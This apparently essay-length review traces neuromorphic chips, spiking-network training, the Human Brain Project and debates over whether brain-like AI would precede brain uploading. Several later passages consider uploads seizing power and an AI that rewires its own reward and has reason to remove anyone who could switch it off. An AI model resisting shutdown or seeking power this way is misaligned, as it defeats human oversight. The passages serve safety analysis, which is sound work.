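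SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, went to the other extreme. It simulates neurons in software on small ARM processors, the type found in phones. Only its communication is brain-like, in that it sends huge numbers of tiny messages instead of a few large ones. The machine was mainly a tool for neuroscientists, so it was designed to let them change the neuron model whenever they like. In 2018 van Albada and colleagues ran a model of about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, representing a square millimetre of cortex, but had to slow it to a twentieth of real time. By 2020 Rhodes and colleagues had it running in real time. They reported that it used a tenth of the energy that supercomputers used for the same model, and about as much as modern GPUs.

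TrueNorth came out of a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By 2014 DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's part of the programme, according to Scientific American's *Brain Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (Merolla, Arthur, Alvarez-Icaza and co-authors) describes a chip with 4,096 identical cores, each with 256 neurons and a 256 by 256 grid of synapses. The chip detected and classified objects in video of 400 by 240 pixels, at 30 frames a second, using 63 milliwatts (65 or 70 in other IBM accounts). TrueNorth could not learn. *Breaking News* (2014), by the project's leader, Dharmendra Modha, presents plasticity as something for a later generation of chips.

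Intel's Loihi, announced in 2017, added on-chip learning. Each of its synapses can follow a programmable rule, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. In one of the first tests, Davies and colleagues (2018) used Loihi to find the few features that best reconstruct an image. On a combined measure of energy and time, Loihi did over a thousand times better than a conventional processor running a standard solver. Researchers later used it to steer an insect-sized drone by sight.

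| System | What it copied | Size | Power | Early tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS | Membrane physics, plasticity | About 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses per wafer | Roughly a kilowatt per wafer | Handwritten digits |
| SpiNNaker | Spike messages; neurons in software | Over a million processor cores | Up to about 100 kilowatts for the whole machine | Simulated cortex, robot navigation |
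| TrueNorth | Spikes, memory beside the neurons | 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses per chip | About 65 milliwatts per chip | Objects in video |
| Loihi | Spikes, local memory, plasticity | About 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses per chip | Under a watt per chip | Image reconstruction, drone control |

The power figures in the table don't rank the machines, because the machines did different work and two of the figures cover far more than one chip. They are also far from the brain's. Modha planned a rack of 4,096 TrueNorth chips, with a trillion synapses, that would use about 4 kilowatts. At that rate, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would need 400 kilowatts. That is far less than the 12 gigawatts he estimated for a real-time simulation on IBM's supercomputers, but still 20,000 times the power of a brain. Five years later, the largest system in the title of Modha (2019),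 in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature — TrueNorth*, had 64 million neurons, while the planned rack would have had 4 billion.

### Did a map of the macaque brain shape TrueNorth?

IBM's project also produced the most comprehensive map then available of the long-distance wiring in a monkey's brain. If that map determined how the chip's cores were connected, then the brain's layout directly guided the hardware design.

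Modha (2010), in *Breaking News*, describes how he and Raghavendra Singh combined 410 anatomical papers into a network of 383 macaque brain regions and 6,602 connections. They found that the number of connections per region tails off faster than it does on the web, so the network has no equivalent of the web's few enormously connected hubs. Air traffic networks, where each link takes up physical resources, show the same pattern. Modha wrote that this finding "will help us design the routing architecture" for a network of chips.

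Two years later, Preissl and colleagues used the map of macaque wiring as a test load for a program that simulated TrueNorth on a supercomputer. They did not yet have a chip. They merged the map's 383 regions into 102, 77 of which had reported connections, and set the size of each from a brain atlas. The atlas gave no volume for 13 regions, so they used the median. Then they rescaled the connections until every region had as many inputs and outputs as its simulated cores could supply. Where the biological data left a choice, they spread connections as widely as possible, because that put the most strain on the simulator. At its largest, the simulation had 65 billion neurons and ran 388 times slower than real time.

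So the engineers fitted the map to the machine. TrueNorth itself has no macaque wiring built in, because any neuron can send its spikes to any core and users can change the destinations. In his 2014 account of the finished chip, Modha doesn't mention the map. He says a different idea inspired the tiling of identical cores, the hypothesis that the cortex repeats one standard small circuit. The inspiration was loose, since a full grid of 256 inputs and 256 neurons is convenient for a chip but nobody has found such a circuit in cortex.

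A more general feature of brain layout probably did help. Long connections in the brain use a lot of resources, so an axon often travels a long way as one fibre and branches near its target. According to the IBM paper that EDACafe (2019) quotes, a spike in TrueNorth likewise crosses the chip as a single message and fans out to many synapses only when it reaches the destination core. One message can replace up to 256. Unless IBM's engineers used the map in ways they did not publish, they took this principle from anatomy, not the measurements. An engineer could have reached the same principle by working out the resources that wires use, as Mead had done in 1990.

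### Training a network that spikes

Building the chips turned out to be easier than finding something for them to run. Backpropagation multiplies each unit's error by the slope of its response. A spiking neuron's output is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Multiplying by zero removes every correction, so the network learns nothing.

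Surrogate gradients get round this with a deliberate fiction. The neuron still fires all-or-nothing when the network runs, but when the training program passes errors backwards, it pretends that the response was smooth. A common choice for the slope is

1 / (1 + β|V − θ|)²

With β = 1 per millivolt and a threshold of 15 millivolts, a neuron at 14 millivolts gets a slope of 1/4, and one at 5 millivolts gets 1/121. Neurons that nearly fired, or only just did, therefore receive most of the correction. This seems reasonable, since a small change in their weights could have changed whether they fired.

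*Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, a 2019 review by Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, helped make the method standard. It works surprisingly well even though it follows the wrong slope. However, a neuron far below its threshold gets almost no correction and may stay silent permanently. Memory use is a larger problem. Each voltage depends on the one before, so the program has to store every neuron's voltage at every time step. Training over 100 steps therefore needs roughly 100 times the memory of an ordinary network of the same size.

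The alternative is to train an ordinary network and convert it, so that each unit's output becomes a firing rate. If a neuron without a leak receives 0.37 at every step and fires whenever its total reaches 1, keeping the remainder, it fires 3 times in 10 steps, which gives a rate of 0.3, and 37 times in 100, which gives the correct 0.37. Matching the precision of an 8-bit number takes about 256 steps, and errors accumulate from layer to layer. Sengupta and colleagues (2019) converted a large image-recognition network and lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, but the converted network needed 2,500 time steps per image. Training a network this way takes relatively little compute, but running it takes many extra spikes, which use up the energy that spiking was supposed to save. Conversion also makes no use of the exact timing of spikes.

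TrueNorth's best results came from surrogate-gradient training, which uses an approximate slope for the spikes. Esser and colleagues (2016) trained convolutional networks this way off the chip. On TrueNorth, these networks came near the best accuracy of the time on eight standard datasets and used 25 to 275 milliwatts. By 2019 Modha was calling TrueNorth a "neural network inference engine", a fair description because the chip runs networks that have already been trained.

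### Why graphics processors kept the market

The obvious objection from people who wanted to use AI was that they needed a GPU anyway. The network that TrueNorth ran at 65 milliwatts had first been trained on a GPU, which could also run it. Katti and colleagues list the remaining obstacles as difficult training, immature software and a shortage of commercial work that naturally suits spikes.

The energy advantage was also smaller than IBM's headline figures implied. *Real-Time Scalable Cortical Computing at 46 Giga-Synaptic OPS/Watt* (2014) claims a roughly 100,000-fold reduction in energy compared with conventional computers simulating TrueNorth's own networks spike by spike. Anyone using a conventional computer to recognise cars in a video would run a convolutional network instead.

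The 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt in that title work out to about 22 picojoules per operation. Katti and colleagues give a higher figure of 400 billion, or 2.5 picojoules each. Nvidia's H100, a much newer GPU, reaches 5.65 trillion low-precision operations per second per watt at its peak, or 0.18 picojoules each. The H100 has far smaller transistors, and it is less efficient in real workloads than at its peak because it has to wait for data. Still, a spiking chip that uses more energy per operation can use less energy overall only if it needs far fewer operations.

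In a 2021 survey of several years of experiments on Intel's Loihi chip, Davies and colleagues at Intel found "modest if any benefit" for conventional networks, in which signals run straight from input to output. The chip did much better, sometimes by orders of magnitude in energy and speed, on networks with feedback loops, precise timing, sparse activity or learning on the chip. This is good evidence that brain-like hardware can improve speed and energy use when it runs brain-like algorithms, but the algorithms that were taking over AI were the conventional kind.

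They were also growing very fast. Since neuromorphic cores store their own weights, the whole network has to fit on the chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights. Storing them at one weight per synapse would have taken about 680 TrueNorth chips, and TrueNorth's synapses are much too coarse for that to have worked. TrueNorth has since been discontinued. Intel and the SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS groups built successors to their own chips.

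### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS got much of their money from the Human Brain Project, which had a far more ambitious aim than better chips. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the project. In 2005 he had started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university, to simulate brain tissue in biological detail on an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a human brain could be built within ten years.

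In 2015 Markram and colleagues published Blue Brain's best-known result, a simulation of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team recorded and reconstructed a sample of cells, filled the volume with copies and variants of them, and used rules to predict where the cells would connect, rather than tracing each synapse. The model reproduced several experimental results that the team hadn't fitted it to, such as how groups of cells respond to stimulation. It did no visual processing or decision-making and learned no task. Later versions had up to 4.2 million neurons. The project closed at the end of 2024 and left its models and software open to others.

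The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 as a ten-year "flagship" with a planned budget of over €1 billion. The project aimed to simulate the human brain, and its supporters said it would lead to new computers and treatments for brain disease. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter threatening a boycott. Many objected to how the project was run and to its decision to drop much of its experimental work on cognition. Others thought a simulation on that scale was premature, because nobody knew which details mattered or how to tell whether the result was right. In a 2015 report, mediators largely agreed with the critics. Markram lost control of the project, and its managers redirected it towards shared tools.

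By the time it ended in September 2023, the project had cost about €600 million. Besides the two neuromorphic machines, it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations. No simulated human brain, or anything close to one, came out of it. Because the project stopped trying early on, that failure is little evidence about whether such a simulation is possible in principle. It does show that ten years and a great deal of computing power could not make up for missing measurements of how real neurons connect and change.

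## From 2008 to 2017: the argument that brain-like AI would come before uploading

To upload a person, researchers would have to work out which details of a brain matter, a question the Human Brain Project left open, and get the answer right for one particular brain. Research that falls short of this could still produce something useful. Between 2008 and 2017, a few philosophers and AI safety researchers argued that it would probably produce brain-like AI, and that it would be bad to get brain-like AI before uploading.

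The discussion grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The announcement of the event, Oxford Martin School's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007), describes uploading as a formidable problem, but one with a well-defined goal that people could apparently reach by extrapolating current technology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the workshop's findings into a technical plan. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, then asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* what else such a plan might lead to. Put together, the argument goes like this:

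1. To upload a person, researchers must be able to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a large enough computer.
2. Work on these abilities will reveal some of the brain's working principles well before all three are good enough for a whole person.
3. A machine that uses those principles needs less detail and less computing power than a faithful copy of a person.
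4. So research towards uploading spills over into brain-like AI, and somebody will probably build brain-like AI before anyone can upload a person.

Bostrom calls this kind of link a technology coupling, because advancing one technology tends to advance the other. The conclusion is only about the order of brain-like AI and uploading, and de novo AI could still arrive before both.

### What an upload needs

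Sandberg and Bostrom's main plan was to preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. To follow the thinnest fibres, they wanted image points about 5 nanometres across in slices about 50 nanometres thick. A brain of 1.4 litres contains roughly 10²¹ such points, so at one byte each the images would fill a billion one-terabyte disks. Software would trace the cells, and experiments on living tissue would supply models of how each type of cell behaves. They estimated that running the model would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if simple spiking neurons are enough, and 10²⁵ if it has to include the cell's chemistry.

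Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, doubted that this would supply enough information. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) points out that an electron microscope records the structure of dead tissue but none of its activity. MRI works on living people but is far too coarse, and single-cell electrodes record only a few cells at a time. Much of the brain's computation also seems to happen inside cells, including in the dendrites and axons. Between neurons, about 10 common transmitters and 200 rarer modulating chemicals are at work, and neurons also influence one another through electric fields. Eth concludes that uploading will probably require nanoscale neural probes, which nobody has built. They would have to be small enough to record inside a living brain at the scale of a synapse, and numerous enough to cover whole circuits.

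Some of Eth's evidence is out of date. He repeats the claim that glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, outnumber neurons ten to one, but the 2009 study behind the figure of 86 billion neurons found about equal numbers. His main objection doesn't depend on that ratio. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to refine their models through repeated experiments on tissue in a dish, but cells in a dish can behave quite differently from cells in a brain. If Eth is right, uploading is further away than the 2008 plan implied, which leaves more time for brain-like AI to arrive first.

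The economist Robin Hanson argued in a blog post, "Bad Emulation Advance", that uploading would be safest if computing power were the last of the necessary abilities to mature. The first uploads would then be slow and expensive, and everyone could see them coming as computers became cheaper. If cell models came last, the scans and cheap computers would already exist, and one team's discovery could produce many uploads almost at once.

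Hanson was considering the disruption that uploads themselves would cause, and he preferred the order that would make their arrival most gradual. That order has a serious drawback, because it also gives brain-like AI its best chance of coming first. If the models are finished but computers are still too small for a whole person, engineers can use the time to build brain-like AI, which needs less computing power. Eth makes the related point that plentiful computing power favours uploading over brain-like AI.

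### Could researchers copy a brain without understanding it?

The most doubtful step is the claim that research on uploading would reveal how the brain works. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, published by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes uploading, reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene discussed such research and concluded that it might not help AI very much. An uploader can copy a brain without explaining its larger algorithms, much as a scribe can copy a text in a language he doesn't read.

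Jonas and Kording could already simulate a microprocessor but failed to explain it, which supports this view. Researchers with a running copy of a brain might be just as puzzled by it.

However, uploading researchers couldn't avoid learning some useful things. An upload that could not form new memories would have permanent amnesia, so they would have to model plasticity well, and brain-like AI most needs a learning rule that works as well as the brain's. They would also have to test their models. The obvious way is to emulate one region and check its output against the real one, which requires at least a rough idea of what the region does.

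Brain-like AI may not require much understanding either. If a team copied a patch of cortex well enough that it learned from whatever signals reached it, engineers could connect thousands of these patches to a camera and a reward signal, and find out by trial and error what the result can do. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between brain-like AI and uploading. Such a brain would probably come before a faithful upload, since many errors that would ruin a person's memories wouldn't stop it from working. So Koene and Sandberg's point shows that uploading could come first, but gives little reason to expect this.

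### Does a brain-like machine take less?

Eth argues that brain-like AI would come before uploading because a brain-like machine has no original that it must match cell by cell. Where neuroscientists don't know how the brain does something, engineers can substitute another algorithm that does the same job. A later essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, goes further. Its author doubts that scientists will soon explain even the simplest worm's nervous system down to its cells, but thinks that engineers could copy or reinvent the brain's "high-level data structures and algorithms" without such an explanation.

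The convolutional network is a precedent for this argument. Fukushima based his working model on one principle of the cat's visual cortex, decades before anyone could hope to emulate all of it. But his model was a component of a vision system, far short of human-level AI.

Brain-like AI needs less detail about the brain than uploading does, but it needs more theory, so it is not necessarily easier. A government that wanted a scan of a whole brain could buy more microscopes, but nobody knows how to turn funding into a theory of the cortex. Brain-like AI might therefore arrive long before uploading, or after it if some essential idea proves hard to find.

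Commercial incentives probably favor brain-like AI arriving before uploading. A model of the hippocampus that improves a robot's memory is worth money immediately, while an upload that is 90% accurate may be worthless or may be a badly damaged person. Companies would therefore have more reason to turn each partial result into a product than to wait for a complete upload. The record since 2005 neither confirms nor refutes this. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project didn't change how AI companies build their systems, but they also never came close to an upload, so they produced little that those companies could have used. A more recent essay, *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, raises the worry again in a stronger form.

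Brain-like AI is more likely than not to come before uploading, if both arrive before human-level de novo AI. This conclusion is weaker than the numbered argument implies, and it is bad news only if brain-like AI is more dangerous than uploading.

### Why Bostrom ranked brain-like AI as the least safe

Bostrom thought brain-like AI was more dangerous than either de novo AI or uploads. In Eth's summary of the ranking, a machine could be safe because its makers designed it cleanly enough to give it the goals they wanted, or because it is a copy of a decent person, with that person's compassion and other values. De novo AI has at least a chance of a clean design, and an upload has a person's values even though its inner workings are messy. Brain-like AI is also messy, and its makers may have copied the way people learn without copying whatever makes them care about one another.

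The ranking has held up only partly. In 2014 many safety researchers imagined de novo AI as a program whose goals someone would have to write down. Nobody writes down a language model's goals, and its makers can't read them off its weights. So de novo AI has lost much of the clarity that placed it above brain-like AI. The case for ranking uploads above brain-like AI has held up better, although an upload would be only as good as the person scanned, and nobody knows how a person would behave after being copied a million times.

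### The second transition

Bostrom also objected to aiming for uploading first. He expected advanced de novo AI to become more powerful than any upload, because the brain's architecture doesn't limit it. People would therefore have to survive its arrival at some point anyway, and developing uploads first would add the risk from uploads before that. If de novo AI came first and went well, it could presumably deal with any danger from uploads later.

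Let u be the risk of catastrophe when uploads arrive, d the risk when de novo AI arrives without them, and d′ the risk when it arrives in a world that already has them. Uploading first is safer if

1 − (1 − u)(1 − d′) < d

If u is 5% and d is 30%, d′ must be below 1 − 0.70/0.95, or about 26%. So if uploads are fairly safe themselves, they would only have to make de novo AI slightly safer to be worth having first.

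Eth thinks uploads would make AI much safer. People would probably choose unusually able and ethical candidates for the first uploads, and psychologists could screen them. Brains tolerate small faults, so small copying errors might not matter. Hanson estimated that uploads might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people do, so a team of them could put a thousand years of thought into AI safety in one calendar year. They could also supply far more feedback to an AI that learns values from human judgements. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, called uploading "not a stable resting point" but also thought it might help people build safe AI.

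But uploads who wanted to build more powerful AI would also think 1,000 times faster, and nothing guarantees that the safety researchers would stay ahead of them. Drawing on Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, Eth also admits that once uploads are cheaper to hire than people, market forces will favor copying the most profitable workers over the most ethical. Hanson expects these uploads to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help, but he also expects fierce competition, which could tempt firms to neglect safeguards.

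Eth's reason for thinking that uploads would not seize power is weaker. He writes that seven billion beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over. But none of them can copy themselves or think 1,000 times faster, as uploads could. Eth relies on that speed when he argues that uploads would make de novo AI safer.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?", thought uploading would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also suggested, less confidently, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because the first population of uploads would then be larger. Scanning first would also leave engineers less time to turn an understanding of the brain into brain-like AI.

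Much of Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis concerns computer security. Uploading looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and publishing the research openly would make it safer still. But if computing time is easy to steal, uploads could upset the balance of power between countries, and open publication might make matters worse. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research. Anyone who worries mainly about brain-like AI has a reason to disagree, because open publication would also give its builders every principle that uploading researchers discovered.

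### Eth's J-curve and the case for probes

Eth summarised the three-way comparison in a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. A straight line slopes down, because a more brain-like machine is messier and harder to give chosen goals. A second line stays low for most of the graph and then curves steeply upwards, because a machine very similar to a brain also has human values. Together they make a J, with de novo AI at the left, brain-like AI at the bottom and uploads at the top right.

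The graph contains no measurements, and its shape follows from an assumption that human values appear only when a machine is almost completely brain-like. If those values depended on a small set of drives that engineers could copy early, the dip might be shallow or absent. The graph's measure of similarity also doesn't specify which parts of the brain are copied. A machine with a copied human cortex and invented drives might be as similar to a brain as one with human drives and an invented cortex, yet differ enormously from it in safety.

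Eth used the curve to argue for faster work on nanoscale probes. He considers them close to essential for uploading but only helpful for brain-like AI, so they should improve the chances of uploads coming first. He concedes that they would also help brain-like AI arrive before de novo AI. But he argues that uploading and brain-like AI depend on similar research and will probably be ready at about the same time, while de novo AI might come much earlier or much later. A gain of a few years is therefore more likely to change whether uploading comes before brain-like AI than whether brain-like AI comes before de novo AI, so the probes could reduce the chance of getting brain-like AI first.

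This is clever, but Eth gives no estimate of any of the gaps. The probes might also speed up brain-like AI years before they helped with uploading, because early versions would record how circuits behave in living brains, and people looking for the brain's working principles lack that kind of data. More generally, Eth advises accelerating the safer technology rather than trying to slow the dangerous one, because so few people work on the safer one that each newcomer makes more difference.

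### An invented example

The effect of such research on total risk depends on which technology it makes more likely to come first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total risk of catastrophe is 30% if de novo AI comes first and 50% if brain-like AI does. If uploading comes first, it carries a 5% risk, and the de novo AI that follows carries a reduced risk of 15%, for a total of 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%.

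Now suppose that a research programme makes de novo AI less likely to come first, and that a share s of the displaced probability goes to uploading while the rest goes to brain-like AI. Total risk falls only if

19.25s + 50(1 − s) < 30

which requires s to be more than about 65%. If the programme displaces 10 percentage points and they split evenly, total risk rises by about half a point. If eight of the ten go to uploading, it falls by about half a point.

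| Invented assumptions | Total risk if uploading comes first | Share that must go to uploading |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 19% | More than 65% |
| Brain-like AI carries a 35% risk | 19% | More than 32% |
| De novo AI carries a 45% risk, or 22.5% after uploads | 26% | More than 21% |
| Uploads do nothing to make de novo AI safer | 33.5% | No share is enough |

In the first row, anyone who accepts that brain-like AI would usually arrive before uploading should oppose the programme, because less than half of the displaced probability would go to uploading. The second row shows that this conclusion depends heavily on Bostrom's ranking. If brain-like AI is only slightly more dangerous than de novo AI, a programme that mostly leads to brain-like AI could still reduce the total risk.

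### The reply from human psychology

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued in 2017 that brain-like AI should not be ranked last for safety. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* argues that it is reasonable to think of an AI as a kind of person if its designers modelled it on people, although safety researchers usually warn against this. Psychology and neuroscience would then help researchers predict what the AI would do.

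They also deny that a clean design offers much protection. Jilk had argued this in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016). Proving that an agent's software is safe takes enormous effort, and engineers would have to repeat the proof after every revision. Writing rules for acceptable behaviour raises questions that no program can settle in general, especially if the agent can improve itself or build successors. Putting a layer of logic in charge doesn't solve this, because the logic governs what the agent intends, not what its actions bring about. Even a successful proof would give little assurance of good results.

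A child learns partly because it is curious and wants to be with other people. Jilk and colleagues think a brain-like machine would need similar drives to become intelligent at all, so they dispute the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Human drives also subside once satisfied, as hunger does after a meal, so a machine with similar drives should be less likely to pursue one goal without limit. Its makers could bring it up among people who treated it well and set good examples.

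The argument about verification is strong, and language models have made it stronger, since their makers can't prove them safe either. It removes much of Bostrom's reason for placing brain-like AI below de novo AI. Jilk and colleagues are also right that it helps to know something about a mind beforehand. Psychologists have long studied how people become addicted, deceive themselves or follow a crowd, and engineers could test a brain-like machine for the same failings. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that expectations about the safety of human-level AI should draw much more on what is known about animals and people.

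The argument about drives assumes, without showing it, that the makers will copy the social drives along with the ability to learn. But brain-like AI is supposed to come early because its makers can leave things out. Jilk and colleagues could answer that a machine without social drives would never become very intelligent. Many people with psychopathy are intelligent despite having little concern for others, which is some evidence against that answer. It isn't decisive, because they still grew up among people and may have had other social motives, such as a wish for status. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, treats brain-like AI with radically non-human motives as the default outcome.

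Copying the social drives might not be enough either, because they include rivalry and loyalty to one's own group as well as affection. Eating satisfies hunger, but money and power serve so many purposes that some people never seem to have enough of them.

In a later chapter, *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and the same two colleagues examined another weakness, that people's preferences drift. Fixing a machine's goals in advance would prevent this, but the machine would keep learning, and its understanding of those goals would change. An AI told to make people happy might eventually decide that heroin was the best method. People have some protection, because they come to value for their own sake things they first valued as a means to an end. A Christian who loses his faith, for example, may go on helping the poor. For this reason the researchers call a human-style motivation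 system "both easier and safer" than fixed goals.

But a machine might be able to edit its own reward system, which people can do only crudely, with drugs. Herd and colleagues imagine a person offered an implant that gives constant bliss, interrupted only long enough for them to eat and stay alive. A person who judges the offer by their present goals will refuse it, because those goals would go unmet, while one who simply maximises future reward will accept. A machine that accepted would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off.

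One remedy is to make the machine fully predict the results of every action and judge them by its present goals. That takes a lot of computation, and the brain often relies on quicker learned guesses about what will be rewarding. Herd and colleagues suggest using quick guesses to guide thoughts and full predictions to choose actions, but they warn that preventing this kind of self-editing may be "prohibitively difficult in practice". Human psychology is of limited help because no person has ever been able to edit themselves in this way.

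One of the four has since backed away from the 2017 paper's optimism. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he still endorses much of the paper's logic but says he only "semi-endorsed" its conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. He now thinks human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a human-like AI probably won't have them. He adds that even people who have them behave well partly because of the society they live in, and an AI would not be in that situation.

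## From 2021: brain-like AI as a learning system with built-in drives

Engineers could copy human intelligence without human social instincts only if the two can be separated. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that they depend on different parts of the brain. By 2021 he was comparing how dopamine guides learning in mammals and fruit flies, and in early 2022 he began a series of 15 blog posts setting out his whole account of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can). He revised the series in January 2026. The changes he highlights in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* do not alter his account of the brain. Many answer objections, and several concern language models, which are officially off-topic but which he finds he has to mention "in more and more places".

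### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that they start life with more or less random connections and produce nothing useful until experience changes them. The parts that learn from scratch form what he calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, amygdala and striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia). He has estimated their share of the brain at about 96%, though in the latest version of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he claims only more than 90% by volume. Genes still set the learning rules, the rough wiring plan and details such as how fast a region learns, but not what the region ends up representing.

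The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Its circuits do particular jobs that the genes specify. These circuits contract the right muscles for vomiting, raise goosebumps in the cold, and make a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead, as an approaching bird would. They also send the learning subsystem the signals it learns from, especially reward. Byrnes thinks a human cortex and a squirrel cortex can use similar learning rules and still produce very different animals, because the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He admits this is oversimplified.

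The mouse's escape also shows why the steering subsystem needs its own senses. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, so they can't connect those neurons to the circuit for running away. The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, detects the shape instead. Such innate detectors are crude. They can respond to sweetness, a scream or a face, but not to debt, exam grades or soy sauce, which exist only in the learned model of the world. The steering subsystem can't read that model directly, which is much of the reason a brain-like AI would be difficult to control.

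Suppose a hungry student remembers that a flatmate has left a cake in the fridge. In Byrnes's account, the decision would go roughly like this (the numbers are invented):

1. The cortex proposes a thought, in this case eating the cake.
2. Learned predictors, chiefly in the striatum and amygdala, estimate which innate signals would follow. One predicts a sweet taste with a strength of 0.8. Another predicts the stress of a row with the flatmate, at 0.5.
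3. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions into a score, with weights that depend on the state of the body. If the student is only slightly hungry, taste might have a weight of 1 and stress a weight of −2, which gives 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The brain drops the thought and the cortex proposes another. Severe hunger might double the weight on taste. The score is then 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, and the student opens the fridge.
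4. The predictors learn from the result. If the cake is stale and the taste signal is only 0.3, the prediction was 0.5 too high. A predictor that corrects a fifth of its error moves from 0.8 to 0.7, and the next time the student is equally hungry the same thought will score only 0.4.

The last step is similar to calculating a temporal-difference error, but for several signals at once. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, from May 2022, Byrnes likens the arrangement to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In a program of this type, one part chooses actions, another estimates their value, and the program plans with a learned model of its surroundings. Engineers already build such programs, though he thinks the brain's version differs from any known algorithm.

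### Why it could come long before uploading

Byrnes argues that building brain-like AI is a much easier goal than understanding the brain. He compares it to a convolutional network, whose training code can fit on a page or two even though nobody can fully explain what all the trained weights do. Developers of brain-like AI would need the equivalent of the training code and could let the machine learn the rest, whereas uploading a mind would require measuring everything that one particular brain has learned.

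The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes, and that covers the whole body. Storing the brain's 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. Most of what distinguishes an adult brain must therefore come from experience and chance. But a short set of instructions isn't necessarily easy to find. The genome's instructions took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and they work only inside cells whose chemistry neuroscientists don't fully understand.

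Engineers could also leave out some parts of the brain. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes points to highly intelligent people born without a sense of smell, and to others who hold down jobs despite being born without a cerebellum or missing an entire hemisphere. The minimum steering subsystem might be simple too. He suggests it could consist of curiosity and something that directs attention to human speech and activity, since a machine with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever. Software can already detect speech well enough for this.

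He also sees no need for neuromorphic chips. A computer that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour comes to $6 an hour, well below the minimum wage in Boston, where he lives. He thinks small companies can already afford enough ordinary chips, or soon will be able to, and lack only the right algorithms.

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take more or less time. That uncertainty is appropriate, because his argument gives no way to predict when someone will have the missing ideas.

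### Does the cortex really learn from scratch?

Byrnes's case depends heavily on this. If evolution had filled the cortex with hundreds of specialised modules, engineers would have to reproduce many of them one by one, and the comparison with a page of training code would fail. Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex runs variations on one procedure. Byrnes needs a weaker claim, since he can accept regions with different wiring and settings as long as their contents are learned.

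Some of the best evidence comes from changes in the input to cortex. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group reported on ferrets whose retinal nerve fibres it had redirected into the hearing pathway at birth. The auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the angle of lines, though they were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex. When light reached the brain only through the rewired side, the ferrets responded as if they saw it. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw a face, and the monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, though they did develop patches that respond to hands.

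Anatomy is harder to interpret. Large cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex can have more than ten times as many dendritic spines as similar cells in its primary visual cortex. The two areas could use one learning method with different settings, or two different methods. Yao and colleagues found in their 2023 atlas of the mouse brain that the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain far more types of neuron than the cortex does. One would expect this if the cortex repeats a general-purpose design and the older structures hold many special-purpose circuits. But researchers sort cells into types by which genes are active, and they can't infer from those types what algorithm the cells run.

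Recordings from young rats count somewhat against Byrnes's view. When pups first explore outside the nest, cells near the hippocampus already signal which way the head is pointing, almost as reliably as in adults. Byrnes could reply that this signal originates in the brainstem, and it probably does. But rudimentary cells that signal location also appear in the hippocampus within days, so at least some hippocampal structure seems to need very little experience.

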